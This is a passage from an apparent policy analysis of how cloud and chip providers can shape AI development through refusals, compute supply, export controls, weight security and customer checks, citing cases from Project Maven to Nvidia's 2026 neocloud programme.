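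A refusal does far more damage to a small customer than to a large developer, which can easily raise the money for a new contract. If a startup had rented 1,000 H100s for a year at the October 2025 price and had to sign a new one-year contract in March, its annual cost would rise from $14.9 million to $20.6 million, and a 30% deposit would be about $6.2 million. One startup backed by the investor Y Combinator went two months without finding a suitable contract for just 120 GPUs, and Y Combinator later set up a cluster for its own companies.

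Railway, a company that runs other people's software in the cloud, shows how long a move can take even without a shortage of AI chips. It decided in 2024 to leave Google Cloud after repeated problems but still had databases there in May 2026, according to CNews' *Потому что может. Google без предупреждения отключил от своего облака гигантскую компанию* (2026). On 19 May, Google suspended Railway's account during an automated sweep for abuse.

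Google restored Railway's suspended account within nine minutes of the first problems, but Railway needed about eight hours to recover fully, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026). Railway's services on other clouds also failed, because they depended on a single program at Google to direct their network traffic, and their stored copies of its instructions expired after about 15 minutes. Railway then said it would remove that dependency. The suspension was an error affecting ordinary hosting, not a refusal of AI work, but an AI developer with several suppliers could have the same hidden weakness.

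### Refusals of AI work

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US Department of Defense use AI to identify objects in drone footage. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon months to prepare. Google also published principles ruling out AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the work, most prominently Palantir, which won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024.

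The Intercept reported in 2019 that one company taking over the work would still run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. If so, Google refused to build the system but continued to supply some of the compute. The longer-lasting change was Google's own pledge on weapons, which it dropped in February 2025.

Google's ban on making deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, affected much smaller customers. Google Colab lets people run code on Google's machines through a web browser, with limited free use of GPUs. In May 2022, Google added deepfakes to the activities it prohibits there. Users of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, began to see warnings that they could lose access to Colab. They could still run the program on a home computer with a good graphics card or pay another provider.

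No one appears to have counted how many people moved elsewhere and how many gave up, so it is unclear how well the ban worked. It probably worked best against casual users, who had neither a suitable computer nor much reason to pay for one. Someone making fraudulent videos for money would have had reason to continue elsewhere.

In December 2023, the news site 404 Media published internal documents from OctoML, a startup that ran image generation for Civitai, a website where people share AI image models. OctoML staff had worried that some of the images might count as child sexual abuse material. OctoML stopped working with Civitai soon after the report. Civitai introduced new safeguards against sexual images of children but kept its image generator. The public record does not clearly show how quickly Civitai replaced OctoML's capacity, or whether it added the safeguards because of OctoML or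 because of the publicity.

Civitai made a larger concession under pressure from card payment processors. In May 2025, it banned models designed to imitate real people, citing the processors' demands and new laws. A website has far fewer ways to accept cards than to rent GPUs, so the processors may have had more power over Civitai than OctoML did.

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft investigated and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September, it announced that it had switched off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its other work for the Israeli military continued.

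By then, the unit had had seven weeks to prepare. The Guardian reported that up to 8,000 terabytes left Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Copying that much data at 100 gigabits per second would take about a week, so the reported speed is plausible. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military has confirmed the move. Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

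The 2026 refusal closest to frontier scale had no known ethical motive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Meta's AI chief for compute, and Meta debated the request before deciding against it for now, according to people familiar with the talks cited in a report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic sent Tom Brown to negotiate with Elon Musk in late March and announced a lease of more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX in May. The report doesn't say whether Meta's refusal came before the SpaceX deal, so SpaceX may not have been a replacement. Still, the deal shows that a rich developer could get a very large amount of compute within about two months of a known meeting, even during a shortage, because a rival had an entire site to rent.

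### Refusals of ordinary hosting

The best-documented refusal by a cloud company is Amazon's removal of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon suspended the site's hosting four days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, saying that Parler had repeatedly failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores at about the same time. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said that most other companies with enough servers had also refused to host it.

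Parler sued Amazon, but a judge declined to order the company to restore service. The site returned on 15 February with a smaller provider, SkySilk, after about five weeks offline. It had a new chief executive and promised to use both people and software to find posts encouraging violence. Apple readmitted the app that spring after Parler made further changes to its moderation.

Amazon's refusal to host Parler kept it offline for five weeks and probably drove away many users. But Parler may have promised better moderation as much because of Apple, whose store was the only normal way to get an app onto an iPhone. Several companies refused Parler within days of each other, without any known agreement, and together they did much more damage than Amazon could have done alone. A frontier AI developer would have more trouble finding a new host than Parler did, because SkySilk could host Parler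 on ordinary servers, which many companies had.

Microsoft cut off email and other office services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 22 July 2025, four days after the European Union placed sanctions on the company. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court had ruled. The withdrawal disrupted Nayara, but the company continued to refine oil throughout. The case was about sanctions, not AI, but it shows that a provider under pressure from two legal systems may not be able to maintain a refusal.

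Customers can also lose a service when the provider has no objection to them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach*, reports that Rackspace is closing its Spot cloud, so its customers will have to move. Closures like this could provide better evidence about the cost of moving than refusals do, because they affect every customer, including small ones that journalists wouldn't write about, and customers have no reason to hide where they went.

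### Refusals that nobody reports

These cases are a poor sample of refusals. Most became public because a customer sued, employees protested or reporters had already investigated the customer. A small company that gives up on its project after a cloud provider turns it away is much less likely to appear in the news. The provider may not want to name it, and the company may not want anyone to know why it was refused. Public cases therefore probably make refusals look less effective than they are. Some bias also runs in the other direction, because a customer that quickly finds another provider has no reason to tell anyone either.

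The cases are also weak evidence about the largest customers. Parler, Civitai and Nayara could all use services that many companies sell, while a developer that needs 100,000 linked GPUs in one place may have only a handful of possible suppliers. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that one such supplier may be willing to sell, even to a rival. No provider is known to have cut off a frontier developer's compute over objections to its conduct, so nobody has seen how other providers would respond.

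Large cloud companies could improve the evidence by publishing how many AI customers they refused and why, without naming them. They could also ask those customers whether they found compute elsewhere, how long it took and what they changed. The answers would miss people who lied about their plans or never replied, but would include some of the customers that gave up.

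## Does the amount of compute change how AI develops?

Withholding compute matters in the long run only if AI would have developed differently with more of it. Developers can improve a model by spending more compute on it or by using better methods, such as a new architecture, a better training procedure or cleaner data. If most improvement comes from better methods that don't themselves depend on compute, providers have much less influence over progress.

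### Separating compute from methods

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much compute those improvements save. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its methods have become three times as efficient, and its effective compute is three times its actual compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They used a standard formula for a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

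L = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the researchers estimated the other values from the models' results. They then let N and D count for more in later years and estimated the rate of increase. If a 2022 model predicted text better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attributed the improvement to better methods.

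"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolation suggests that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. Compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A different calculation averaged each factor's contribution to the improvement between pairs of models and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute.

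The two causes can't be cleanly separated in this history, because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods on any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that this assumption could be a serious problem, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. Even so, his best guess is now higher than that estimate, with methods improving about tenfold a year (80% interval of 2 to 50) once later stages of training are included.

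Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a gain of about threefold each year from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Matching a capability is often much easier than reaching it first.

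Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than better algorithms. Larger models now generate much of that data, so better data depends partly on compute. The usual estimates count the compute used to train a small model but leave out the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data, so some of the apparent progress in methods comes from the larger model's compute.

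### Methods that pay off only at scale

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models, removed one algorithmic improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute each weaker version needed. Most improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they raised it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

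The biggest efficiency gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. This gain grew with scale: the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance, but 29 times as efficient at a higher level that required more compute. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gives a gain of 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at scale, multiplies that by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

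A developer that adopted the transformer and invented nothing else could therefore seem to improve its methods every year, compared with an LSTM, just by training larger models. Its methods would show no progress compared with an ordinary transformer. The same estimates suggest that developers with very small training budgets gained only about 20-fold from better methods over the whole period.

The extrapolation is very long, though. Epoch AI notes that the largest LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while the 2023 budget is about 10^22. The experiments also leave out reasoning training and most improvements in data. According to Epoch, the experiments were small partly because the researchers were short of compute.

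Finding better methods takes compute too. Epoch AI found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used most of their research and development compute for things other than final training runs, as OpenAI did. Developers use some of this compute to test ideas at a realistic scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

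The best evidence on the other side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s, but among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled every year. These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because a method that someone can invent on eight chips may need thousands before it is much use.

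### What a compute slowdown would do

Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve threefold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. If its compute stopped growing and its methods kept improving at the same rate, progress measured on a logarithmic scale would continue at 44% of its old speed. But if nine-tenths of the improvement in methods came from using them at larger scale, progress would fall to about 4% of its old speed. The effect of a compute shortage therefore depends greatly on how much of the improvement in methods comes from larger scale.

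Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A. Methods improve through experiments, which use compute E:

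dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ says how much extra experiments help, and β says how much harder new ideas get to find as methods improve. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. When training and experiments both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Everything on the right is constant except g, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. If compute stops growing, methods still improve, but more and more slowly.

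The researchers checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers then applied their forecasting model to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, which implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. Under those projections, systems that could do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% reliability would be seven years.

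These delays are long because the model assumes that compute, not researchers, limits the discovery of new methods. If AI systems could do the research themselves without many more chips, the delays could be much shorter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. Labour replaces compute easily in its main model, but hardly at all in an alternative that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The available data don't yet show which model is right.

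Frontier developers may face a slowdown even if no supplier withholds anything. OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow faster than the world's total compute by taking a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, reaching roughly 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop, because chips would keep improving and companies could still do research with the compute they had. But decisions by chip and memory manufacturers would then affect frontier developers much more directly than now.

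A supplier that withholds capacity once causes a fixed delay, as the delay formula showed. To cause a growing delay, it would have to slow the growth of compute. If the world's compute grew 2.7-fold a year instead of threefold, a milestone five years away would arrive about six months late, and compute after five years would be 41% lower than with threefold growth. TSMC or the main memory manufacturers could perhaps slow growth that much by declining to build factories for years, but no cloud company could do it alone.

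### Export controls and the Chinese lag

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. These restrictions are the closest thing we have to an experiment on compute, because they cut one group of developers off from the best chips while their rivals could still buy them. If compute matters, Chinese developers should be behind.

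Chinese AI models are behind American ones, but only by months. They have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

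Epoch AI found that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Both estimates may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, some private testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

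Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so they probably make its model look better than it is.

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts that at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

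China can't quickly make up the difference itself. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. Epoch AI expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then. Nvidia would therefore still produce about 100 times as much computing power. Software for Chinese chips is also often unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

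This is a poor experiment, though, because Chinese developers had more compute than the rules alone suggest, which makes compute look less important than it is. Chinese companies have smuggled chips into the country and rented capacity abroad. Nobody knows exactly how much, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know either without requiring providers to check their customers. The *LLM History Series*, an online presentation, reports that DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, built up tens of thousands of Nvidia A100s and H800s before the rules stopped it. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, so High-Flyer must have bought its H800s between the two rounds of controls.

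Chinese developers can also learn from American models by training on their answers, a practice often loosely called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. The smallest of those models lost more of that ability, especially on a harder science test. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% in mathematics and 62.1% in science, while one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%.

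China's lag depends partly on American compute, because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation. If every developer had a tenth as much compute, those American models would be weaker. The lag is therefore some evidence of how well a follower copes with fewer chips, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone had fewer.

### What the lag implies about compute

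One reading is that export controls work, since Chinese developers have remained behind despite smuggled chips, distillation and many talented researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

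The other reading is that the controls have achieved little, or have encouraged the competition they were meant to prevent. DW reports that Chinese companies responded by building many open models on "good enough" technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones. It isn't always clear how much training they do. DeepSeek V4 reportedly used Huawei's chips for some of its training, but Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage used its chips.

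Compute could matter much even if the lag is only seven months, because a large compute gap would produce a lag close to that when the whole field is moving fast. The table applies the delay formula to effective compute, assuming that frontier compute grows fourfold a year and that both sides have equally good methods at any given date.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a third of the compute |
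|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 9.5 months |
| 3× | 11 months | 5.3 months |
| 10× | 7.5 months | 3.6 months |

If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a tenfold compute gap would by itself put a developer 7.5 months behind. If they improve threefold a year, the developer would be 11 months behind, and distillation would have to explain why the real lag is shorter. The calculation can't prove that compute causes the lag. Chinese developers might have been behind anyway, and if better methods help mainly at large scale, they would be less effective for the developer with less compute.

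SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* doubts that any single average is useful. It describes a cycle in which a frontier developer jumps ahead with an advance such as reasoning, then others work out how it was done and close most of the gap. An average taken just after a jump would make chips look much more important than an average taken just before the next one.

The controls probably have a larger effect than one provider could achieve by refusing to sell. They bind every American chip company, they have lasted four years, and the state enforces them. Even so, Chinese developers are only months behind, and not all of that gap is due to the controls. A developer refused by a single cloud company would have many more alternatives than Chinese developers have.

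### Pace, and when a delay matters

When suppliers build less computing capacity, capable AI systems arrive later. A provider that affects only the pace of progress usually shifts the timing of an outcome very little, because other providers replace part of what it withholds.

A delay is useful if something worthwhile happens during it, or if it changes who leads. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and adequate safeguards will take 30. A six-month delay to the capability would be enough if work on the safeguards continued as before. But that work also needs compute and advanced models to study. If each month of delay holds up the safeguards by half a month, the delay has to last a year. In general, a delay of d months works if:

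d × (1 − k) ≥ gap

where k is the fraction of the delay that also falls on the safeguards. If k is 1, no delay is long enough.

The effect of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. OpenAI overhauled its security during its September pause. A developer whose chips arrive late might instead cut its safety testing to catch up with rivals. Even a helpful delay postpones medical research and any other good work the systems would have done.

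### The ranking of firms and countries

Cloud companies are more likely to change which developer leads than to change the pace of the whole field. Epoch AI looked at whether developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying others' methods or using distillation. It concluded that distillation might close a several-fold gap, but all three together probably wouldn't close a tenfold one. Developers with more compute can also copy ideas from those with less, and richer developers can pay more for researchers.

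The leading AI developers have similar enough amounts of compute that one contract can affect their ranking. On Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from OpenAI to Anthropic would have put Anthropic ahead. Colossus 1, which SpaceX chose to rent to Anthropic in 2026, holds about that many. Both developers had more compute by then, so the same capacity would have affected their ranking less.

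A difference in compute like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic is worth only one or two months of progress, by the calculation in the table. It would affect the direction of AI only if the leader could use those months for something lasting, such as setting a safety standard that others follow or speeding up its own research with its best models. Epoch AI thinks the advantage from faster research is small so far but could widen the lead of companies with more compute within a few years. If so, a provider's choice of customer would matter more in the late 2020s than it does now. A provider could then affect the direction of AI by favouring the more careful developer, if it can tell which one that is.

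Governments have more influence than providers over how countries rank in compute. A single cloud company could rent capacity to Chinese developers through a foreign subsidiary, but it couldn't change national compute totals much. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia could change those totals, which is why governments regulate their sales.

### The number of capable actors

As methods improve, reaching a given capability takes less compute, so more people can do it. If methods improve threefold a year, a group with a hundredth of the compute needed to train some dangerous model today will be able to train it in a little over four years without any extra chips. At tenfold a year it would take two years, and at MIRI's rate of 60-fold, about 13 months. A provider can't prevent this by refusing the group more compute, but it can stop it from happening sooner.

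Small groups may wait longer than this, because some methods help only at scale. But they don't have to train a model if someone publishes one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so most people who want to use it need a hosting company. That company can refuse particular users, but its refusal will no longer matter once a laptop can run something equally capable. A hosting company can therefore delay wide access to a capability, but the delay is useful only if people use it to prepare, for example by repairing software that the model could attack.

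### The security of model weights

Model weights are the parameters of a finished model. Anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it, and would need only enough compute to run it. Security differs from the other routes because a theft could cancel years of advantage in training compute in a day. Unlike a delay in getting chips, the loss would also be permanent, because a developer can never get back every copy of a stolen file.

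Providers can directly affect whether model weights are stolen because the weights sit on their machines. A data-centre owner decides who can enter the building, which employees can reach the servers, and how quickly someone notices an unusual transfer. The transfer would take only minutes over a fast connection. A provider that prevents a theft could change which countries and groups have a capability, as well as when they get it.

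More compute can make models harder to secure. A developer that spreads its work over dozens of sites has more buildings to protect and more staff to trust, and in a compute shortage it may accept a supplier it would otherwise reject. Good security helps only while a thief has no easier way to get an equivalent model. If an open-weight model will match the stolen one in four months, good security delays the thief by four months.

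### Compute for safety research

Safety researchers need compute to test models, study what happens inside them and train versions with known faults, but they use little compared with frontier developers. Giving them a thousand H100s would hardly affect the pace of AI development, since that is less than 0.1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Compute granted to an independent group is harder to divert than compute that a developer reserves for its own safety work, because the group has no commercial models to train.

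How much extra compute would help safety researchers depends on what they lack. Barnett's finding suggests that researchers can do a lot of useful work on a few chips, at least when they are trying to make training more efficient. Some safety problems may appear only in the largest models, however, and researchers can't study those with extra chips unless the developer also gives them access to the models. The results can help developers build more capable systems as well as safer ones. Still, a provider that funds this work can make safeguards arrive sooner without speeding up the dangerous capability by nearly as much. By the calculation above, that is worth as much as a delay of the same length. It could change the direction of AI if the safeguards would otherwise have arrived too late.

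## Contracts, customer checks and legal duties that limit use

A cloud company can keep dangerous customers off its machines only if it knows who its customers are and has the right to turn them away. Its contracts already give it much of that right, but companies wrote most of these terms to prevent fraud, spam and unpaid bills, so they fit AI development poorly.

### From application to termination

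Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open a small cloud account in minutes, but getting AI chips usually takes longer. Amazon and Google typically give new accounts a quota of zero for their most powerful GPUs, so customers have to ask for more. The quotas ration chips and limit losses from stolen cards, and also give staff a chance to ask what the chips are for. A customer that wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team, which will at least check that the customer can pay.

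A know-your-customer check verifies who a customer is and who controls it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that providers collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners, then check these against government registers. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Ownership matters because a shell company can pass an identity check while hiding the people behind it. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold, so the provider also has to check who controls the company.

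A provider may not know whose work it is running, because a customer can rent capacity and pass it on to someone else. Google's standard terms forbid this unless the customer has a separate reseller agreement. Egan and Heim want providers to investigate anyone who sublets large amounts of compute. A contract can require resellers to apply the same checks as the provider and name their customers on request, but a reseller has good reason to withhold those names, since the provider could sell to the customers directly.

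If someone complains about a customer, or an automated system flags one, the provider usually sends a warning before suspending the account. Google's terms give customers 24 hours to correct a violation before suspension, except in emergencies. Amazon can suspend an account immediately if the customer's activity threatens security or could make Amazon legally liable. It can also end an ordinary contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A suspended developer may lose access to the saved copy of its model that it would need to continue a training run elsewhere.

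Amazon normally keeps a departing customer's data for 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it. US authorities can order a provider to preserve records for 90 days and can extend the order once. Both periods are short for AI, because a model might cause harm a year after its developer closed the account. Investigators would then need records of who rented the chips, though not a copy of everything on them.

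A customer that thinks the provider made a mistake generally has to appeal to the provider itself. The customer can also sue, but Parler sued Amazon and failed to get its service restored.

### What published terms forbid

The acceptable use policies that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had published by 2025 were much stricter about hacking than about AI training. Amazon's policy forbids violating the security of any computer or network, Microsoft's forbids attempts to gain unauthorised access, and Google's forbids spreading viruses. The neocloud CoreWeave has general rules against illegal activity and attacks on other systems. A developer could probably train a model that is very good at hacking without breaking any of these rules, as long as nobody used it to hack.

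The three hyperscalers' general policies did not limit the size of the models customers could train or require safety tests before release. The main restrictions on training were commercial. Amazon and Google, for example, barred customers from using some of their AI services to build competing ones. Google's restriction doesn't stop Anthropic from training a competitor to Gemini on Google's TPUs, because Anthropic is renting chips and not training on Gemini's answers.

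The rules on weapons also depend on which service the customer uses. Amazon's responsible AI policy forbids using its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. The policy covers services such as hosted models, but not a model that a customer builds on ordinary rented GPUs. Google's standard terms exclude activities, such as weaponry, in which using the service, or a failure of it, could kill or seriously injure someone. Microsoft similarly restricts uses in which a failure could be deadly. Such terms are partly meant to limit the provider's liability if an outage causes a death.

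A provider's published terms matter most to customers that can't negotiate. A frontier developer signs its own contract, which is usually secret and may give it longer notice or narrower grounds for suspension. The developers whose models could do the most damage therefore have the most power to weaken a provider's standard terms. But a provider can use the same negotiations to add conditions, such as security standards, that it wouldn't impose on a student renting one GPU.

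### Closer checks above a compute threshold

Checking the owners of every small customer would cost a lot and reveal little about frontier AI. Egan and Heim would require full checks only for customers whose total compute reaches roughly the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. They don't give a number, but GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to outside estimates.

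A provider can estimate a customer's total from its bill:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations at their peak 16-bit speed, or 1.0 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40% utilisation. The bill shows the number of chips and hours but not the utilisation, so the provider can't be sure whether the customer has passed the threshold. The total may also cover far more than one model's final training. Egan and Heim note that development can use two to four times as much compute as the final training.

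Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached 100% without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access. They expect few borderline cases because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

A customer could try to avoid the checks by splitting its work among providers. Suppose it needs 2.4 × 10^25 operations and buys a third from each of three providers. Each provider would record 8 × 10^24, or 40% of the threshold, and none would get the first warning. Bank customers similarly broke large sums into smaller deposits when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The United States eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

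Splitting one training run among providers at the same time is difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in a single cluster. Using the providers in sequence would be easier. The customer could train for a month with one company, copy the saved model to another in minutes, and continue there. The customer could also split experiments or inference among providers, since these don't need one large cluster.

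Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. If the customer used a different shell company each time, the providers would have to compare beneficial owners instead. Egan and Heim worry that competitors who exchange customer information could break antitrust law, so they want the government to publish guidance first. American regulators have already said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

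A fixed threshold would also become less useful as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 7 × 10^23 three years later. Lowering the threshold to match would cover many ordinary companies. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly, and they admit that some dangerous specialised models need so little compute that no reasonable threshold would cover them.

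Proponents of requiring compute providers to check their customers argue that the scheme would be cheap because it would affect only a few providers and customers. Identity checks in finance, which cover vastly more customers, are a discouraging comparison. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. A compute scheme would probably need serious penalties too, since a provider that checks customers carefully could lose business to one that doesn't.

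### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should do more than check customers' identities. It proposes that they act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Airlines already do something similar when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some passengers board.

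If a law required developers to get a licence before training a model above a certain size, a compute provider acting as a record keeper would store the developer's identity and the number of chip-hours it used. As a verifier, the provider would check that the developer had a licence and was following its terms. If the developer had no licence or broke its terms, the provider would act as an enforcer and restrict its access to compute. As a securer, the provider would protect the model from theft throughout.

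Security is the easiest of the four to defend, because customers want it anyway. Heim and colleagues stress that providers and developers share responsibility for it, since a provider's guards and firewalls can't protect a developer that is careless with its own passwords. Record keeping is also fairly uncontroversial, since providers need most of the same information for billing. Heim and colleagues think providers should usually keep these records private unless a law or warrant requires them to hand them over.

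Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference and estimate how much compute a job used, without reading the customer's data. But providers couldn't confirm which training data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. A licence with detailed safety conditions would therefore need an inspector other than the provider.

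Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when a company uses its own data centres, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by calling its work internal. But three of the five best-resourced American developers run mostly on their own or their parent companies' chips. In those cases the provider would be checking its own company, and only an outside auditor or regulator could make the check credible.

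### Nvidia and its customers' customers

Chip designers can also set conditions on how others rent out their hardware. In July 2026, Nvidia introduced a programme to help neoclouds finance new data centres. Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment for part of a site's capacity, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue and reassures its lenders. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the revenue above that minimum. By 26 July, Nvidia had committed $36 billion, usually for six years.

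In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies in the programme to lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. Nvidia also wanted them to spread their capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of renting most of it to one large customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, which relayed the report. The Journal said Nvidia had paused some deals, partly because some cloud companies objected and partly because its own staff worried about antitrust law.

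An Nvidia spokesperson denied the pause, telling Tom's Hardware that the programme was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". The statement doesn't address the part of the report about customer approval, and it is compatible with a pause in some deals but not others.

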